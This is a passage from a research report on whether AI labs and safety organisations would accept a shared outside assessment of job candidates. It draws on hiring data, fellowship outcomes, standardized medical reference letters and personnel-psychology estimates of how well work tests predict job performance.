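# Would AI labs trust an outside assessment of candidates for AI safety jobs?

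## Background: hiring for AI safety work and the idea of an outside assessment

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes experiments on how models behave, the engineering those experiments need, computer security, public policy, and running the organisations that do this work. Each employer in the field screens job applicants from scratch, although largely the same people apply to many of them. People in the field have therefore proposed, more than once, that an outside body assess candidates a single time and let every employer use the result. This would save a lot of duplicated effort if employers trusted the result. Employers that didn't trust it would still run their own tests, and candidates would have one more test to take.

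### Who hires, and for what

The best-known employers are the labs, meaning the companies that develop frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other employers include safety organisations, meaning the nonprofits, government institutes and small companies that work on AI safety outside the labs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is one of the larger of these organisations.

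The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours runs a job board for the field. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the jobs that 540 organisations advertised there between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each posting with the main skills the job requires, often more than one.

| Employer | Postings | Most common skills (share of postings) |
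|---|---|---|
| Labs | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

The count has gaps. More than half of the postings came from employers that Zurek did not sort into any group, many of them small companies. AISI accounts for 215 of the 386 public-sector postings. Jobs that employers fill privately never reach the board, so Zurek expects senior roles to be badly under-represented.

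Researchers design experiments and write up what they find, and research engineers build the software the experiments run on, though Anthropic tells applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world* that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering. Policy staff study regulation, lobby governments or write a lab's internal rules. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment and events. About 19% of the postings carried the operations tag, but the true share may be nearer 15% because the tag also covered strategy until mid-2024.

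Most proposals for a shared assessment are aimed at researchers. Research skills appear in fewer than half of the postings from every group except universities, and they rank third among the skills in lab postings. Even a good shared research test would not apply to most lab vacancies on this board.

### A typical hiring round

A hiring round usually starts with a CV and written answers. According to AISI's *Careers* page, technical applicants can then expect one or two skills assessments, followed by two to four interviews, including a conversation with the institute's leadership. Policy and operations applicants have a similar number of interviews but only sometimes get a task or a presentation to prepare.

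AI labs often give applicants a timed coding exercise early in the hiring process. Software engineers who apply to Anthropic talk to a recruiter for half an hour and then take a coding challenge of 60 to 90 minutes, according to *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, a guide that an interview-preparation company compiled from conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026. Applicants with a referral may skip the challenge. The *Anthropic Software Engineer Interview Guide* from Hello Interview, a rival company, describes the exercise as a project on CodeSignal, a commercial testing platform.

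Many safety organisations also set a work test, a task of several hours that imitates the job and is scored by the employer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, pays candidates for a test of five to ten hours and grades it without knowing whose work it is. Epoch AI's *Our Hiring Process* lists the test last, after three interviews, presumably because it is the most demanding step for everyone. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, sets code screens and take-home tests. METR's *Careers* page also mentions a work trial, in which the candidate does real work alongside the employer before the hiring decision. The trial typically lasts about two days, in person, and METR pays for it.

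Anthropic spends the time on interviews instead. Its final round takes four to five hours and covers more coding, the design of larger systems, and the candidate's experience. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that every candidate also has a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. An outside coding score does not show how a candidate would answer that question. Reference checks come last, and at safety organisations a reference from someone whose standards the employer already knows can outweigh all the earlier stages.

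The employer then keeps what it has learned about applicants to itself. Anthropic gives no feedback on CVs or interviews and generally asks applicants to wait twelve months before applying again. A near-miss finalist, someone who reached the last stage but did not get the job, may have spent six or seven hours being assessed by Anthropic and has no record of the results to show the next employer.

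AI is also changing the hiring sequence. In July 2025, Anthropic let candidates use AI to polish an application but not in take-home tests or live interviews, unless the company said otherwise (*How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, 2025). By October 2026 one Anthropic engineering manager, Felix Rieseberg, had dropped coding interviews because Claude did better at them than most applicants, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). This was one manager's decision, not company policy, but it fits what Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found across the company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*: a smaller share of junior technical hiring, and managers who put more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. An outside assessor who built a good coding test in 2025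 might already be measuring the wrong thing.

### Why people want a shared assessment

The most obvious reason is the number of applications. Kairos, a nonprofit that runs training programmes for the field, received 6,000 applications in 2026 for a single round of SPAR, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos judged many of the new applications to be weaker, but the number of strong ones also grew, though more slowly, so its staff now have to find more good people among far more applicants.

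Many research fellowships, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor for several months, are even more selective than those training programmes. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at many of them below 3%, and notes that reviewers facing thousands of applications have very little time for each.

Jobs also attract many applicants. One employer told Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili, who interviewed employers and career changers in 2026, that a single special-projects post received 670 applications. Accounts of the time spent reading each application ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes. At those rates, reading 670 applications would take from just under six hours to about 56 hours, before any testing. In a comment on Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, one reader assumed 300 to 500 applicants per position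 and concluded that employers must be rejecting many people about as capable as those they hire. One hiring manager told Linnik and Ismaili much the same thing, and routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance.

Nobody has measured how much time applicants spend, and the only figure is a rough illustration by Linnik and Ismaili, who chose cautious inputs. If 500 people each spend four hours on one vacancy, that is 2,000 hours, four of them spent by the person who gets the job. Even if nine in ten applications are AI-written filler that took almost no effort, the other 50 people still spend 200 hours.

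The figure is also a poor guide to how much time a shared assessment could save, because the saving comes only from avoiding repeated tests. Someone who applies to five employers and takes a four-hour test for each spends 20 hours on tests. One shared test would cut that to four hours, provided all five employers dropped their own.

Programmes could also try simpler fixes. Zurek suggests telling rejected applicants if they met the bar, sharing the names of people who narrowly missed out, or letting those people go straight to the interview stage at other programmes. Kairos is already piloting a shared database of candidates called Talent Commons. But Zurek also points out that two programmes that look alike from the outside, such as the MATS and Astra fellowships, may want different people, so someone who narrowly missed out on one could be a poor match for the other.

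### What career changers report

Newcomers with long careers behind them complain instead that employers cannot interpret their existing evidence of ability. Linnik and Ismaili collected the fullest account of this in two rounds of interviews. In the first, they approached about 20 safety organisations and got seven interviews and one written reply. The second round added 25 interviews. Eighteen were with professionals trying to move into the field, who averaged about 15 years of experience in areas such as technology, law and government. The other seven were with organisation leaders and people who match candidates to jobs.

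Nine of the candidates did not know which signals employers cared about. One, with a decade of product experience, heard that building something would show initiative, but nobody could say what kind of project would count, or with which employers. Another went through eight stages in eight months, including a work trial and two work tests that took eight hours in total, for a job managing a small team.

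Employers' accounts partly support this. Three organisations admitted they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the community: which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined, and whether they knew the vocabulary. A mid-career grantmaker who commented on Roman's overview attributed a rejection by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, to an "obvious lack of field signal".

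These interviews are limited evidence, mainly because nobody checked how good the candidates were. Most of the career changers came forward after reading the first article, so people with a grievance had more reason to take part. The interviewers did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking. The interviewers were also changing careers themselves and planned to build a remedy. Their first round of interviews leaned towards governance and fieldbuilding groups, so it is weak evidence about labs.

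That last gap matters because the employers had a rival explanation. Some said that many genuine applicants could not do the work when tested, and one found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials while someone with a less obvious background excelled. So either employers misread good credentials, or credentials are a poor guide to who can do the job. A fair outside test would help in either case, because it would show which candidates can do the work regardless of their CVs.

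One interviewee pointed to a precedent, the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States. Applicants from any graduate field took one national assessment, and those who passed got what the interviewee called a "free ticket" that every federal agency recognised. Two paid years followed, in which the fellow and the agency could find out whether they suited each other. But those agencies all belong to one employer, the federal government, whereas AI labs compete with each other for staff and no one can order them to accept the same assessment.

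### Forms of outside signal and levels of reliance

A third-party signal is information about a candidate's ability that comes from an assessor, meaning someone other than the candidate or the hiring employer. The simplest form is a test score. A certificate may show only that the holder finished a course. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of organisations in the field named the training they thought most useful for job hunters. Courses from BlueDot, a training nonprofit, came first, ahead of the Talos Fellowship and MATS. The leaders were asked only which training they would recommend as preparation, not whether they would accept a course certificate in place of a test.

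A fellowship mentor's evaluation goes deeper because the mentor has watched the person work for months, but it depends on how strict the mentor is. An assessor can also keep a vetted pool, a list of people it has already judged to be good, for employers to search when they have a vacancy. Another form is a record of past finalist places, which shows that someone reached the last stage of hiring at, say, METR. This record takes almost no extra work to produce because the employer has already assessed the candidate.

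How much any of these is worth depends on what the employer does with it. There are four levels of reliance.

| Level of reliance | What the employer does | What a misleading signal costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Contacts people it would otherwise have missed, then runs its full process | A message or a short call |
| Skipping a first screen | Sends the candidate past the CV review or the opening test | An interview slot |
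| Replacing a test | Drops one of its own tests and keeps the other stages | A weak candidate may come close to an offer |
| Deciding the hire | Makes an offer on the strength of the signal | A bad hire |

Anthropic reportedly lets some referred engineers skip its coding challenge, so a colleague's recommendation replaces a first screen. This saves the candidate about an hour. The large savings behind the 2,000-hour estimate start only when employers replace their own tests, and mistakes are then also much harder to catch. An employer may be happy to phone someone because they have a course certificate, but before it gives up its own work test, it can reasonably ask for evidence of predictive validity, the correlation between a selection score and how well people later do the job.

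## Outside signals that employers already use: references, fellowships and bought-in coding tests

AI safety employers already use outside information about candidates, mostly without formal evidence that it predicts performance. They trust some kinds far more than others, and these preferences are a good guide to what else they might accept.

### References from people the employer knows

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with research mentors in Berkeley and London, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, safety organisations, think tanks and government bodies. They relied most on having worked with the candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. MATS concluded that this gave employers much richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. Such an endorsement is a calibrated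 reference, because the employer knows what that colleague means by "very good".

The preference exists because technical organisations have few senior researchers who can manage newcomers, and each can properly mentor only a handful of people. Employers therefore want people who need little supervision, and a test lasting a few hours is a poor way to find out how someone works alone for a month.

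Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They asked instead for a structured evaluation from the mentor at the end of a fellowship, covering execution speed, communication, independence and research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions without constant guidance. This is close to asking for a shared assessment, but the employers wanted it from researchers they already knew, so an unfamiliar testing body would first have to earn their trust.

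John Teichman did all the study's interviews himself and wrote up his impressions without counts, so we can't tell how many of the 23 interviewees held each view or whether labs differed from safety organisations. Fewer of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also runs the kind of programme that its findings favour. Still, its admissions records are consistent with those findings. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that references from AI safety organisations best predicted which applicants mentors would rank.

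Other employers sound more relaxed about credentials, at least outside research. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on the 80,000 Hours survey that produced the ranking of courses and fellowships described earlier. Several of the 38 leaders thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough AI background to be hired, except in technical research roles. The leaders also urged applicants to publish projects, blog posts and videos, which employers can judge without an assessor. Barnes was writing for job hunters and reports what leaders advised, which may differ from how they hire.

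For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers at safety organisations with fewer than 50 staff. The managers wanted people with a strong track record who can lead work independently and who care about AI risk. The article recommends BlueDot's own free 30-hour course, which it says employers view as a strong signal of motivation. This claim is partly an advertisement for the course. It also concerns only motivation, and BlueDot does not report any employer dropping a test because an applicant had taken the course.

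A hiring manager at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests AI models, already valued evidence of real work in 2023. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, the manager described two imaginary applicants for a job in interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Both have a decent background and interesting ideas, but one has also finished a three-month project with public code. The manager explained that the project makes that applicant far easier to judge, including on persistence and productivity. The manager had also run 70 to 100 interviews that year and thought good interviews revealed more than expected. That is a more favourable view of interviews than MATS heard two years later, though it relies on the manager's own sense of having judged people correctly.

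### What a fellowship reveals and what it teaches

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic researchers pitch projects and then mentor the fellows for four months, usually towards a public paper. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it full time. In an earlier advertisement, with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic said that over 40% had received a full-time offer. Some people decline offers, and the later figure covers more cohorts, so the drop doesn't show that fellows have become less likely to get a job there.

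A rate above 35% is high for a field where one vacancy can draw 670 applications, but its cause is unclear. The fellows had passed a demanding selection. They then spent four months learning from Anthropic researchers, who also found out how good the fellows were. The advertisement also sought people interested in a permanent job at Anthropic. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help separate these effects, but Anthropic has not published one.

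Anthropic has little need to separate what its fellowship teaches people from what it reveals about them, because either way it ends up with someone who can do the work. An outside assessor does need to separate the two, because a one-day test can at best reproduce what the fellowship reveals. If much of the fellowship's value lies in the teaching, many of the people Anthropic eventually hired might have looked unremarkable on a test taken four months earlier.

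Employers also disagree about how long they need to observe candidates. Some told MATS that three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who performs well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials purely for hiring, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. This second group was apparently willing to give up the teaching, but still wanted to observe candidates themselves.

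When Anthropic hires one of its own fellows, it relies on the opinion of its own staff. A mentor's opinion is an outside signal only when a different employer asks for it. The distinction is less clear at MATS, whose mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI and METR, among others. In one large group of projects, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research pitch ideas to fellows, and according to MATS the participants often end up working at those same places. A fellow with an Anthropic mentor can therefore apply to Anthropic with a reference from inside the company. About 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, but this is weak evidence that employers would trust an assessment from MATS itself.

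A fellowship also doesn't help with every lab job. MATS's interviewees distinguished safety research from the engineering work of building safety measures into a lab's products. Labs fill the engineering roles largely from their existing staff, who already know the company's systems. Former fellows have a better chance at the research roles.

A programme that rates its own graduates has reasons to be generous. MATS advertises its placement record, and a mentor may have spent three months mentoring a fellow and written a paper with them. MATS mentors already score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in those scores, depending on the cohort. Employers would therefore learn less from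 them than from four independent scores. Scores would probably also rise once mentors knew that a low one could keep a fellow from getting a job.

Labs give outsiders the largest role in selection when they fill these temporary places. In its advertisement for the Fellows Program, Anthropic names Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, as its official recruiting partner. Constellation manages both the applications and the interviews. OpenAI (2026) launched a pilot Safety Fellowship that offers workspace at Constellation and directs applicants' questions to a Constellation email address. Constellation also runs its own *Astra Fellowship*, with mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

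One outside body already deals with applicants to programmes at two competing labs. Neither lab says it pools the results, and each programme takes its own applications. The stakes are also lower than in permanent hiring, though still significant. A poorly chosen Anthropic fellow costs roughly $125,000 in stipend and computing at the advertised rates and takes up a mentor's time, but the commitment ends after four months.

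### Bought-in coding tests

Some programmes buy a test from a company. MATS says that many of its technical streams, each led by one or more mentors, require a coding test such as CodeSignal. Applicants to the stream run by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also take a work test that involves about 12 hours of research. This division is sensible because basic coding is similar enough everywhere that a programme can buy a test for it, while a mentor who wants to see research judgement has to design the task.

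The Anthropic Fellows Program has used CodeSignal too, according to candidates' anonymous posts on Glassdoor, an employer review site. In Glassdoor's *AI Safety Fellow Interview* (2025), a candidate from January 2025 describes four questions in 90 minutes, with instructions that speed and correctness mattered but tidy code did not. According to an email quoted by another candidate, from September 2025, Anthropic would next weigh the application, the CodeSignal result and written references together. Those who advanced would have two 55-minute coding rounds, one of them on working with language models, and a 15-minute research discussion with an Anthropic researcher.

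Two further posts suggest that the score was only one part of the decision. A candidate in November 2025 reported being rejected despite scoring above the stated requirement. In March 2026 another said that the recruiter contacted referees first and sent the test only after the references had checked out. All four accounts come from anonymous candidates who received no offer and may be wrong about why. The reported order does match Anthropic's advertisement, which places the reference check before the technical assessments.

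MATS and Anthropic buy the test from CodeSignal, but each decides what score is good enough and whether a strong reference can make up for a low score. Either can raise the passing score when applications surge. Accepting another body's verdict that a candidate is "good enough" would mean giving up that control. Neither advertises that it accepts a score earned in the other's process, even though both have used the same supplier. Buying a test also does not establish that its scores predict research performance, which MATS has begun to check against its own records.

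An employer can use CodeSignal without relying on an outside assessment. For technical jobs, Anthropic now lists CodeSignal and Google's Colab as tools for live coding, during which candidates may look things up. Used that way, CodeSignal is a shared screen for writing code, and Anthropic alone judges the candidates.

### Where outside signals enter the labs' own hiring

The published hiring steps for permanent jobs leave little room for an outside assessment. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes a résumé review, introductory calls, one or more skills assessments and then four to six hours of final interviews. Google DeepMind holds initial, skills and final interviews in a process that takes four to ten weeks. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, gives a fuller list of stages for one research team than the general AISI process described earlier.

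| Employer | Its own assessments | Outside signals it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Live coding for technical roles, conversational interviews for others | Independent research, blog posts, open-source code |
| OpenAI | Skills assessments, then finals with 4–6 people | References, possibly at the decision stage |
| Google DeepMind | Initial, skills and final interviews | Referrals from staff who can vouch for the candidate's work |
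| AISI (misuse research) | Screening call, research interview, technical assessment, behavioural interview, leadership interview | Peer-reviewed publications, security clearance |

None of the four mentions a certificate or outside score that would replace a hiring stage. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell applicants they value ability more than credentials. This helps people with unusual backgrounds, and about half of Anthropic's technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning. But a lab that sets credentials aside has to do a lot of its own testing to find out what each applicant can do.

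Outside signals matter more before the tests begin. OpenAI employs "sourcers", recruiters who look for people to approach. One told the OpenAI Forum that they track who is joining which company, who is working on interesting ideas and who has just raised money. Anyone they bring in still has a call and a technical screen. Google DeepMind lets staff refer former colleagues, fellow alumni and friends, but only if they can vouch for the person's work. Strangers who get in touch online don't qualify. This rule keeps referrals informative, since staff who recommended anyone who asked would soon stop being useful as referees.

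An outside exam would fit most easily at the start of technical screening. In an older interview on Google DeepMind's website, a researcher recalled that the first stage covered mathematics, statistics, machine learning and computer science, and that coding came in later stages. Those subjects are much the same at every lab. Another organisation could not run a final interview about one team's research plans in advance.

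AISI requires one kind of external check, which is for security. Successful candidates must pass a criminal record check and obtain baseline clearance before they can start. These checks can rule people out, but passing them is not a reason to hire someone as a researcher.

### A reference form that makes candidates comparable

American emergency medicine has thirty years of experience with the kind of structured evaluation that employers requested from MATS. Medical students apply for residencies, the hospital posts in which new doctors train in a specialty. Before applying, they work in one or more emergency departments, and the doctors who supervised them write reference letters. By the mid-1990s, readers found these letters long, inconsistent and hard to compare. *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) describes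 how the specialty's council of residency directors set up a task force in 1995 and replaced the letters with a standard form, now called the Standardized Letter of Evaluation.

The writer rates qualities such as work ethic, teamwork and the ability to form a diagnosis and a plan. Since 2012 the form has capped free comments at 250 words, partly because writers were using the space to advertise their hospitals. The most distinctive part was two comparative rankings. *The SLOE 2.0 becomes the subjective letter of evaluation* (Golden, Li and Stull, 2023) reproduces their wording. In the first, the writer ranked the student in the top 10%, top third, middle third or lower third of the candidates they had recommended in the past academic year. In the second, the writer used the same bands to estimate the student's place on their own programme's rank list, which lists applicants in order of preference.

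Each letter must also show how the programme distributed its ratings the year before, so readers can see whether "top 10%" is rare or routine from that hospital. This gives readers who don't know the referee some of the information an employer gets from knowing a referee personally.

The two rankings can differ because an excellent student may be a poor match for one hospital. Golden and colleagues cite earlier research in which 19% of applicants received different answers to the two questions, and 68% of that group did worse on the rank list. Golden and colleagues objected when the 2022 revision dropped the comparison with other candidates and kept the rank-list question. A fellowship form would have the same problem. If an Anthropic mentor answers "would you hire this person?", the answer reflects both the fellow's ability and Anthropic's current needs, but OpenAI wants to know only about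 the ability.

Residency directors treat the letters as among the most important parts of an application, both when choosing whom to interview and when ranking candidates afterwards. Selection committees read these letters faster than free-form ones and agree more about what they mean. The programmes still hold their own interviews, so the letters alone do not decide who gets the post.

Inflation has been the persistent problem. *Emergency Medicine Clerkship Grading Scheme, Grade, and Rank-List Distribution* (Mannix, Beardsley and colleagues, 2024) collected the rank-list positions reported for 6,221 students in letters from 264 programmes. The table compares these figures with those from 2016–17 and with the shares expected if students were spread evenly over the rank lists.

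| Estimated position | Even spread | 2016–17 | 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 18% | 17.6% |
| Rest of the top third | 23% | 37% | 36.5% |
| Middle third | 33% | 35% | 34.1% |
| Lower third | 33% | 10% | 11.8% |

Writers placed 54% of students in the top third. Some of those ratings may be accurate, since programmes could well prefer students they have worked with to strangers. That preference less easily explains why the lower third is nearly empty. Grades are even less informative at pass/fail programmes, where one student out of 1,964 failed.

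The residency directors have tried many remedies for lenient ratings, including training and written guidance, though many writers never read the guidance. Some writers were altering the form, so in 2016 the directors moved it to a website where writers couldn't edit it. They later set each rating to the middle of the scale by default and added a warning when a writer chose an extreme rating. Hegarty and colleagues report that training, revised forms and these prompts all reduced leniency. But hospitals still differ in how generously they rate, and the rank-list figures barely changed between 2016–17 and 2022–23.

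Group letters are another remedy, and residency directors trust them more than letters from one person. Love, Doty and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergency Medicine Group Standardized Letter of Evaluation as a Workplace-based Assessment*, asked 146 programmes what went into their group letters. Nearly all used the committee members' own experience of the student and shift cards, which are short ratings that supervisors fill in after a shift. Individual writers give slightly higher ratings than groups on average, but the gap shrinks or reverses when the individual directs the student placement. Both individuals and groups are more generous when they write few letters a year, so practice at writing letters may matter more than how many people sign them.

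Ratings in reference letters also depend on the writer's position. *Variability in Standardized Letters of Evaluation* (Gore, Hegarty and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,526 letters from doctors at hospitals with an emergency medicine residency and 161 from doctors at hospitals without one. Doctors at hospitals without a residency gave 71% of students the top mark for work ethic, compared with 50% at hospitals with one. The students may have differed, and 161 letters is a small sample. One plausible reason for the gap is that doctors who run residencies also have to read these letters and work with the residents they choose. Students also tend to get higher ratings from their home institution than from hospitals they visit. *A Comparison of Standardized Letters of Evaluation for Emergency Medicine Residency Applicants* (Wilson, Laoteppitaks and Chandra, 2020) found a significant difference between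 the two kinds of letter among 721 applicants who had both. A fellowship that evaluates its own fellows is in the same position as the home institution.

For most of the letter's history, there was little evidence that it predicted how good a doctor someone would become, because the published studies were few and small. National data presented in 2025 linked the competitiveness of applicants' letters to their later ratings as residents and to whether they finished the training. Residency directors had by then relied on the letter for decades, so a profession can come to trust a signal well before anyone has validated it. This trust was easier to build because the letter's writers and readers were largely the same people.

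AI safety has some of that overlap, since many MATS mentors work for the organisations that hire fellows, but most mentors assess few fellows. The typical emergency medicine programme in Mannix and colleagues' data wrote 21 letters, while MATS's summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A mentor with one fellow cannot say who was in the top third that year, and has no record of past ratings for a reader to check. Nanda, who has mentored about 60 people, is an exception. MATS's research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week, could compare fellows across projects and write a group evaluation with each mentor. They would know enough to do this well, but they would be rating their own employer's graduates.

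## How well work tests predict performance in a job

Work tests have more evidence behind them than the residency letters did, because psychologists have since the early twentieth century compared job candidates' scores with their later performance. An outside assessor could therefore start from the published average for how well work tests predict performance. But that average has fallen, psychologists disagree about how to calculate it, and it combines results from many kinds of job, most of them unlike AI safety research.

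### What a validity figure means

To check how well a test predicts job performance, an employer compares people's test scores with a later measure of how well they do the job, which psychologists call the criterion. The criterion is usually a supervisor's rating, though some studies use sales or production records. The test's predictive validity is the correlation, written *r*, between the scores and the criterion. An *r* of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and an *r* of 1 means they predict it perfectly.

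To compare tests marked on different scales, psychologists convert scores into standard scores, which count how many standard deviations someone is above or below the average applicant. The standard deviation measures spread: in a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. When an employer picks people by their test scores, their expected advantage in performance over the average applicant is:

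expected gain = *r* × mean standard score of those selected

Psychologists estimated the correlation (*r*) between work-test scores and job performance at 0.54 in 1984 and 0.33 in 2005. If an employer hires the top 10% of scorers, their scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. They would be expected to outperform randomly chosen candidates by about 0.95 standard deviations of job performance if *r* = 0.54, or about 0.58 if *r* = 0.33.

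Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, estimated that a worker one standard deviation above average produces 48% more than the average worker in managerial and professional jobs, and 19% more in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs. By that estimate, professionals hired with the weaker test would produce about 28% more than people hired at random from the same applicants, and those hired with the stronger test about 45% more. An employer that already has a reasonable hiring process gains less, because the gain comes only from the increase in *r* over that process.

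The gain also grows as the employer becomes choosier, so a mediocre test is worth more in AI safety than in most fields. Schmidt and Hunter put the usual hiring rate at between 30% and 70% of applicants and thought that few organisations could reject 99%. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3%. The top 3% of scorers have a mean standard score of about 2.27, so even the weaker test would give a gain of 0.75 standard deviations.

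Selecting candidates by a work test would still lead to many mistakes. If the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.33, about 27% of the people in the top tenth on the test would perform worse in the job than the average applicant. If it is 0.54, about 14% would.

### Two corrections to the raw correlation

An employer learns how well its hires perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed. If it hired people for their test scores, their scores are all high, and the small differences among them predict performance poorly even when the test separates strong applicants from weak ones. Psychologists call this distortion range restriction.

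Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, work out the case of an employer that hires the top half of applicants on a test alone. The standard deviation of scores among the new staff is then only 0.60 times what it was among all applicants. The standard correction, which R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives for users of the R statistics software, is:

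*R* = *r*(*S*/*s*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²(*S*/*s*)²)

Here *r* is the correlation among staff, *S* is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants, *s* is the standard deviation among staff, and *R* is the estimated correlation among all applicants. If *r* is 0.20 and *S*/*s* is 1/0.60, or 1.67, then *R* is about 0.32. The test was therefore fairly useful for choosing from the full pool, even though the employer's records showed only a weak correlation among staff.

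The other correction adjusts for unreliable ratings of job performance. Two supervisors who rate the same workers often disagree, and the correlation between their ratings measures how reliable one supervisor's rating is. Dividing *r*, the correlation between test scores and ratings, by the square root of that reliability estimates how well the test would predict performance if the employer could measure performance without error. A raw correlation of 0.26 and a reliability of 0.60 give 0.26/√0.60, or about 0.34. The correction keeps disagreement between supervisors from lowering the estimate of how well the test predicts performance, but it doesn't make the test any better at picking people.

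Both corrections need figures that many studies never recorded. Much of the disagreement among psychologists is about what to assume instead.

### How the estimate for work tests fell

Psychologists call a work test a "work sample". According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), such tests should predict performance well because candidates do part of the job itself. A reasoning test gives only indirect evidence that someone may do the job well.

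*Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (Hunter and Hunter, 1984) got the figure of 0.54 by combining the results of earlier studies. Schmidt and Hunter repeated the figure in 1998, and it was the highest among the 19 hiring methods they compared.

*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) found several flaws in the older evidence. Hunter and Hunter did not list the studies they used. An important review from the 1970s counted job-knowledge tests as work samples, and some of its results came from comparing only the best and worst thirds of workers, which exaggerates a correlation by leaving out everyone in the middle. In other studies, the person who rated a worker's performance had also run the test or knew the score. Six results with this last flaw had an average correlation of 0.69. A fellowship's results would be similarly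 inflated if the mentor who marked an applicant's work test also rated that person's research afterwards.

Without the flawed studies, the average correlation between work test scores and job performance was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for unreliable measures of performance. The corrected average was 0.31 for studies published after 1982 and 0.40 for older ones. Only one result came from job applicants. The rest came from people who already had the job, who may try less hard on a test than applicants do.

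Sackett and colleagues kept the 0.33 estimate for work tests when they revised the estimates for a wide range of hiring methods. Better data explain the drop from 0.54. They lowered other estimates by rejecting routine corrections for range restriction, but the 0.54 had never included such a correction.

The table shows the old and new estimates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In a structured interview, interviewers ask every applicant the same planned questions and score the answers in a fixed way. The last column gives the value that a method should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

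| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end of revised range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Labs spend hours on interviews, which seems sensible only if the interviews are structured. An outside assessor that asked a lab to replace a well-run structured interview with a work test would probably be offering a weaker predictor of job performance.

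Employers design the methods at the top of the revised list for a particular job. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for custom-made selection over off-the-shelf products, at least where accuracy is the only concern. A shared assessment would be an off-the-shelf product for every lab that used it, though better design might make up some of the lost accuracy. In assessment centres, where candidates do a series of simulated work exercises, ratings predict performance better when psychologists and managers assess candidates together than when either group does it alone. A shared body could afford both testing specialists and working researchers, while a safety organisation with 20 staff probably couldn't afford both.

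According to the revised estimates, a method's validity may vary more from one workplace to another than Schmidt and Hunter believed. They thought it hardly varied, and argued that most of the apparent variation was chance because a typical study had only 40 to 70 employees. If so, an assessor could simply quote the average. But in the revised estimates, validity across the middle 80% of settings ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews and from about 0.21 to 0.45 for work tests. An assessor would therefore need evidence to convince labs that its own work test was near the top of that range.

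### The dispute over range restriction

About 80% of validation studies test people who already have the job, and the others test applicants and measure their performance later. Only the studies of applicants record how widely scores vary in the whole applicant pool, so earlier reviewers usually used them to estimate the correction for range restriction, then applied the same correction to every study.

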